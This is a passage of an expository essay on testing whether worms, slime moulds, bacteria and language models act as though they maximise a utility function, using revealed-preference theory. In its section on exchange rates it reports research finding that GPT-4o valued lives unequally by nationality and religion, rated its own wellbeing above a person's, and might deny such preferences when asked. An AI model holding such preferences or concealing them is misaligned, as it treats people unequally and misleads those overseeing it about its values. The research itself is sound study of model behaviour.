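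The practical side of the dispute can be tested experimentally. Researchers could build simulated organisms and keep their goals and models secret from two groups of investigators. Both groups could change the environment and observe behaviour, but only the second could also read and alter the organisms' internal states. Each group would then predict what the organisms do in new environments where the most likely goals lead to different choices. If the second group still made better predictions no matter how many experiments the first group ran, behaviour would not be enough. Theorists could help by extending the results on world models to agents with their own goals, and by showing when experiments identify the variables those goals depend on.

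An experimenter could look in a bacterium for a single internal state that functions as a belief about food. Altering that state should change both how the cell swims and which digestive enzymes it makes, as real evidence of food would. *E. coli* controls swimming and enzyme production through largely separate machinery, so the experimenter might well find no such state. Someone who requires the model to be inside the system would then have to deny that the cell's utility function takes food as an input, even if the goal of getting food still predicted both its swimming and its enzyme production.

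## Tests on worms, slime moulds, bacteria and language models

Researchers can test whether an organism's choices fit a utility function without finding a belief about food inside the organism. They decide in advance which outcomes the function ranks and what the organism has to give up to get them, then look for choices that contradict each other. Economists developed the most exact test of this kind for shoppers.

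### How a budget tests a shopper

Suppose two shoppers each have $8 a week to spend on oranges and apples. In week 1 an orange costs $2 and an apple $1, and in week 2 the prices are swapped.

| | Buys in week 1 | Buys in week 2 | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 oranges, 4 apples | 4 oranges, 2 apples | $10 | $10 |
| Ben | 3 oranges, 2 apples | 2 oranges, 3 apples | $7 | $7 |

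Anna couldn't have afforded her week 2 basket in week 1, or her week 1 basket in week 2, so her choices can't conflict. They are what she would buy if her utility were the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples. Ben could have bought his week 2 basket in week 1 and had a dollar left for more fruit, so he must rank his week 1 basket higher. His choice in week 2 implies that he ranks his week 2 basket higher. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit fits both of his choices.

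The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Let $p_t$ be the prices on occasion $t$ and $x_t$ the basket bought, so that $p_t\cdot x_s$ is what basket $x_s$ would have cost on occasion $t$. Buying $x_t$ reveals that it is at least as good as $x_s$ if $p_t\cdot x_t\ge p_t\cdot x_s$, and a chain of such comparisons reveals the same about the baskets at its two ends. Whenever $x_t$ is revealed to be at least as good as $x_s$, the axiom requires

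$$p_s\cdot x_s\le p_s\cdot x_t.$$

The condition is that the shopper never buys a basket when a cheaper one would have been at least as good. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of choices satisfies this condition exactly when some increasing utility function makes every chosen basket the best one the shopper could afford.

The budget is the measuring stick. We can add dollars, and a spare dollar always buys more fruit, so we only need to assume that more fruit is better. We can also measure how badly someone fails to maximise utility. Ben's contradiction disappears if we treat him as wasting an eighth of his budget each week, so his score on Afriat's efficiency index is 7/8. It also disappears if we count an orange in week 1 and an orange in week 2 as different goods, just as Maurice could remove his circle by splitting outcomes.

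The test can be too easy to pass. Choices from two budgets can contradict each other only if the shopper can afford something under each budget that she can't afford under the other, and even then most choices pass. With the prices above, a shopper contradicts herself only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on oranges when they are expensive and less than one third when they are cheap. Someone who divided her money at random would pass eight times out of nine.

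### Worms that pay in swallows

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues gave this test to a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. The two goods were bacteria that the worm eats, one of which makes it grow faster. The researchers clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams, each carrying one food, and let its head swing from side to side. For 12 minutes, they used electrodes to count the throat contractions, called pumps, with which the worm swallows.

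Pumps took the place of dollars. A worm that pumps in one stream cannot use the same pump in the other, and if a stream is twice as dense, each pump brings in twice as many bacteria, so the price is halved. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be the densities of the better and the poorer food. A worm that spends a fraction $f$ of its pumps on the better food gets amounts proportional to

$$q_H=f\,d_H,\qquad q_M=(1-f)\,d_M.$$

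The researchers tried seven pairs of densities on 203 worms. About half the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. When the densities were equal, both groups preferred the better food, and the worms with experience of it preferred it more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups spent most of their pumps on the poorer one. Neither group's average choices broke the axiom, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well:

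$$U=\bigl(\beta q_H^{\rho}+(1-\beta)q_M^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the better food, and $\rho$ determines how easily one food can replace the other. Both were higher for the worms with experience.

Each worm met only one pair of densities, so the experiment could not test whether any single worm chose consistently. The utility function describes an average worm, and the stock market example showed that a group and its members can differ in whether they have one. The test was also easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices across the seven budgets would pass 87% of the time.

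They therefore used a curve fitted to the worms' choices to predict what worms would choose from a set of 11 budgets, on which random choices pass the test only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 98%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also proved that choices always pass if the share of pumps spent on a food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser. The fitted curve had this shape, so the predicted choices could fail only through sampling noise.

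A worm that could not detect food would still pass the test if it swung its head evenly between the two streams. It would make half its pumps in each stream, whatever the food densities, and on any set of budgets those choices would maximise $q_H\times q_M$, the same function that fits Anna's choices. The worms' passing is therefore weaker evidence that they take account of food than the fact that the share of pumps they made in each stream changed with density and experience.

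The same worms do badly if utility is defined over a different domain, such as the total amount of food swallowed. To maximise that, a worm should stay in the denser stream, but the worms usually ate from both. Scoring them on growth makes little difference. Worms grow at a rate of about 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one, so in a simple model that multiplies growth rate by density, the denser stream still gives more growth at every unequal pair of densities tested. If the poorer food is three times as dense, a worm that divides its pumps equally gets about 31% less growth than it could. Part of the shortfall may be mechanical, since a worm that keeps waving its head can't stay entirely in one stream. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the worms are probably not maximising fitness, at least as far as food intake goes, and leave open what the worms do maximise.

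Measuring in seconds instead of pumps would hardly change the result, because the worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both streams. A more recent experiment, *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, varied how hard the food was to eat. Worms valued the more difficult food less, much as economic models predict. The likely mechanism was a difference in how quickly they left each patch.

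The same species looks less consistent when researchers test it without a budget. Katzen and colleagues cite experiments in which worms chose between pairs of smells, or had an extra option. The worms' preferences were mostly consistent, with a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces inconsistent choices like these to single sensory neurons.

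Katzen and colleagues also looked for utility inside the worm. They recorded from AWC, one of 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to bacteria, while switching between the two foods. Its activity was strongest when the two foods were about equally dense, and did not follow either the utility that their fitted function gave to the worms' choices or the worms' preference for the better food. Utility might still be spread over several neurons, but the mechanism they propose doesn't require it to be stored anywhere. A circuit that turns the head a little further towards whichever side smells better could produce the whole pattern of choices.

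### Slime moulds and the third option

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons and spends most of its life as one large cell with many nuclei. It searches for food by sending out a network of tendrils, according to National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the mould consistently picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as calories, temperature or light. Katzen and colleagues list it among the organisms whose choices between pairs are transitive.

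Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, also tested whether adding an option changes the mould's choices. The domain was the type of food, and the mould gave up one food by going to another, but the foods had no prices. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved moulds chose between a food they had liked a lot and one they had liked less. When the experimenters added a third food that was liked even less, the moulds chose their favourite much more often.

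Random mistakes can't explain this. Suppose each food's utility varies from trial to trial, and the mould always goes to the food with the highest utility at the time. On any trial where its favourite beats both other foods, the favourite would also have beaten the middle one alone. Adding the worst food therefore can't increase the favourite's share of choices. So although a utility function over foods could fit the choices between pairs, none fits all the moulds' choices, even with this kind of noise, unless the utilities depend on what else is in the dish.

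The result could change if we scored the mould on its food intake over a longer period. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can break transitivity and the rule that an extra option shouldn't change the ranking of the others. This can happen because the food available now is evidence about what will be available soon.

Suppose food A provides 10 units and takes 10 minutes to eat, while food B provides 3 units and takes 2 minutes. An animal that picks B then has 8 minutes to feed elsewhere. In rich surroundings, where it can gain 1 unit a minute, picking B yields $3+8=11$ units in 10 minutes and picking A yields 10, so it should choose B. If a poor food C is also present, and C usually means that the surroundings provide only half a unit a minute, B yields $3+4=7$ units and the animal should choose A. Adding C reverses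 its choice between A and B without changing its goal.

The third-option experiment doesn't show whether slime moulds treat poor food as a sign of poor surroundings. An experimenter could test this by raising some moulds where good food usually follows poor food and others where it never does. If the third option affected both groups in the same way, this explanation would look much weaker.

Some brainless decision-makers do not always show the effect. A *Temnothorax* ant colony chooses a new nest without any one ant deciding for the rest. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that in some situations an extra option does not disturb the colony's choice.

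### What *E. coli* makes of its sugar

Earlier examples scored *E. coli* on where it swims. Biologists have also tested what it does with sugar once the sugar is inside. The cell can break sugar down to make ATP, use it to build new cell material (biomass), or release part of it as waste, and the rate of each chemical reaction is called a flux. If the amounts of the intermediate chemicals are steady, each must form as fast as the cell uses it up. This gives a set of equations,

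$$Sv=0,$$

where $v$ lists the fluxes and $S$ records how much of each chemical each reaction makes or uses. Many lists of fluxes satisfy the equations. A biologist can choose a quantity for the cell to maximise, calculate which fluxes would be best, and compare them with real ones, which researchers measure by feeding the cells sugar that contains a heavier form of carbon and seeing where the carbon goes.

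Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, compared 11 possible objectives, combined with eight optional constraints, under six conditions. No objective was best under all six.

| Condition | Objective that predicted the fluxes best |
|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, respiring with oxygen or nitrate | ATP yield, in a nonlinear form |
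| Continuous culture with scarce nutrients | total ATP yield or biomass yield, in a linear form |

Chiu and Segre (2008) summarise these results in a paper on inferring such objectives from data. A yield is an amount per unit of sugar, so sugar is the measuring stick. Schuetz and colleagues suggest that the successful objectives partly reflect how natural selection has shaped the regulation of metabolism. But a biologist who tested only well-fed cells would have named a different objective from one who tested only starved cells.

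Five years later, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues tested whether the cells might be balancing several objectives in *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (2012). They compared 54 objectives with 44 sets of measured fluxes and found five that matched under some conditions. No two of the five could account for all the measurements. The best combination of three was a high ATP yield, a high biomass yield and a low total flux. The third objective treats total chemical activity, like sugar use, as something to keep low.

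A cell is on the Pareto surface when it can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. All 44 measurements lay within 0.025 of this surface, on a scale where each objective runs from 0 to 1. They were much closer to it than the average of 10,000 randomly generated sets of fluxes that obeyed the same equations. Other species of bacteria were also close to the surface, but mutants of one species, with strongly altered fluxes, lay further below it.

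A cell on the Pareto surface may still be maximising one utility function, such as a weighted sum of the three objectives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can score 1 on ATP and 0.2 on biomass, or 0.8 on both, with the same total flux. With equal weights on ATP and biomass, the balanced option scores higher, 1.6 to 1.2. If ATP counts four times as much as biomass, the option with more ATP scores higher, 4.2 to 4.

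But one set of weights probably doesn't fit all the cells. Cells with plenty of glucose clustered in one region of the surface, while cells on a limited supply were spread out between high ATP yield and high biomass yield, depending on how fast they grew. In the researchers' model, both groups had the same combinations available. If this is true of real cells, a utility function over the three objectives would have to rank all the combinations they chose equally, just as a utility function for the cell that went to well A from the left and well B from the right would have to rank the two wells equally. We could avoid this by adding the sugar supply or the growth rate to the function's domain. The real options may also have differed in ways the model left out, in which case the cells may have had a single utility function, as Anna did when prices changed.

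A cell slightly below the surface may be less wasteful than it seems if we widen the domain from one food to several. The researchers calculated that a cell exactly on the surface would need to change its fluxes a lot when its food changed, and that a cell slightly below it would need to change them less. They tested this on *E. coli* that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into cells that switched quickly between the two foods and cells that switched slowly but grew faster on glucose. Among 15 clones, the fast switchers needed smaller changes in their fluxes than their ancestors did, and the slow switchers needed larger ones.

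### What language models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the stated preferences of large language models. They used 500 outcomes described in text, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders.

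The main experiment reportedly covered 18 open models and five proprietary ones. The proprietary models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 (all 2024). The open ones came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families of 2023 and 2024. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results are for an earlier generation.

Because the answers varied, they treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $m$ be $x$'s mean minus $y$'s, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The language model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the area to the left of $z$ under the standard bell curve. If $x$'s mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

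A good fit to the answers used for fitting would be weak evidence, because there were 500 means and 500 variances to adjust. The researchers therefore tested predictions on answers they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also counted circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Fewer than 1% of these sets were circular for the largest models, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose the winner of each pair by tossing a coin.

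Several other results became more regular in larger models. The utility a model assigned to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The researchers also wrote 20 small scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result, and larger models tended to assign higher utility to the better starting points. This pattern did not hold when a scenario used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion. A simple program could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that utility to choose.

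Choices between pairs can't show the effect that Latty and Beekman found, because there is never a third option. The nearest thing to a test of it was a set of open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but the fitted function was still wrong about just under 40% of the answers.

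### Exchange rates between lives

The findings that seem most alarming concern how much of one thing a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities $N$ of a good $X$, such as lives in a given country, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The model also assigned more utility to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

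An exchange rate may depend on the quantities involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 1 for Japan and 1.15 for the United States, and that $b$ is 2.65 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth about 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 549, or 5.5 each. A single rate holds at every quantity only if the two curves have the same slope.

The exchange rates may also be sensitive to wording. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of a programming task. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, but the correlation mostly tests whether very different outcomes keep their ranking. Utilities ran from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.25 in a few outcomes would hardly affect a correlation over hundreds. If a country's slope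 were 0.25, though, a rewording that raised its curve by 0.25 would multiply its exchange rate by $e$, about 2.7.

Every version that keeps the original question is somewhat ambiguous, because the question describes the options as observations and asks about the state of the world they imply. A report that ten people in some country have recovered from an illness could suggest other things about that country, and the model may be ranking those too. Wentworth's example of a person ranking worlds from pictures raised the same problem. Stating that everything else is equal would remove some of the ambiguity.

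Sometimes a model's answer depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models. But an even split could also come from a preferential gap. Thornley's test of adding a small bonus would help distinguish a gap from indifference, because a model that is indifferent at $3,000 should choose the money at $3,010.

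### Choices that cost nothing

In the question about the car, dollars work like a measuring stick. Dollar amounts can be added, and the model chooses larger sums over the car and the car over smaller sums, so the sum at which it switches gives a price for the car. But the model never receives the money or the car, and choosing one doesn't leave it with less of anything, whereas a worm that uses a pump in one stream can't use that pump in the other.

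Stated choices therefore have a measuring stick only within the scenario described in the question. This is enough to test whether a model's answers about dollars or lives contradict each other, but not whether the model would give up anything to bring about the outcomes it chooses. A person may answer a survey about charity consistently but never donate, and a model's stated preferences could likewise be very consistent but have no effect on what it does when writing code.

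To test for more than this, researchers would need something that is scarce for the model. They could limit the tool calls or words it can use to finish a task that it otherwise works hard to complete, and let it use some of them to make one of two further outcomes more likely. They could vary how many calls each outcome requires and apply Afriat's test to the model's choices. They would first have to check that the model does better on the task with more calls and doesn't leave them unused. Otherwise it might give up nothing by using calls on the outcomes, just as it gives up nothing by stating a choice.
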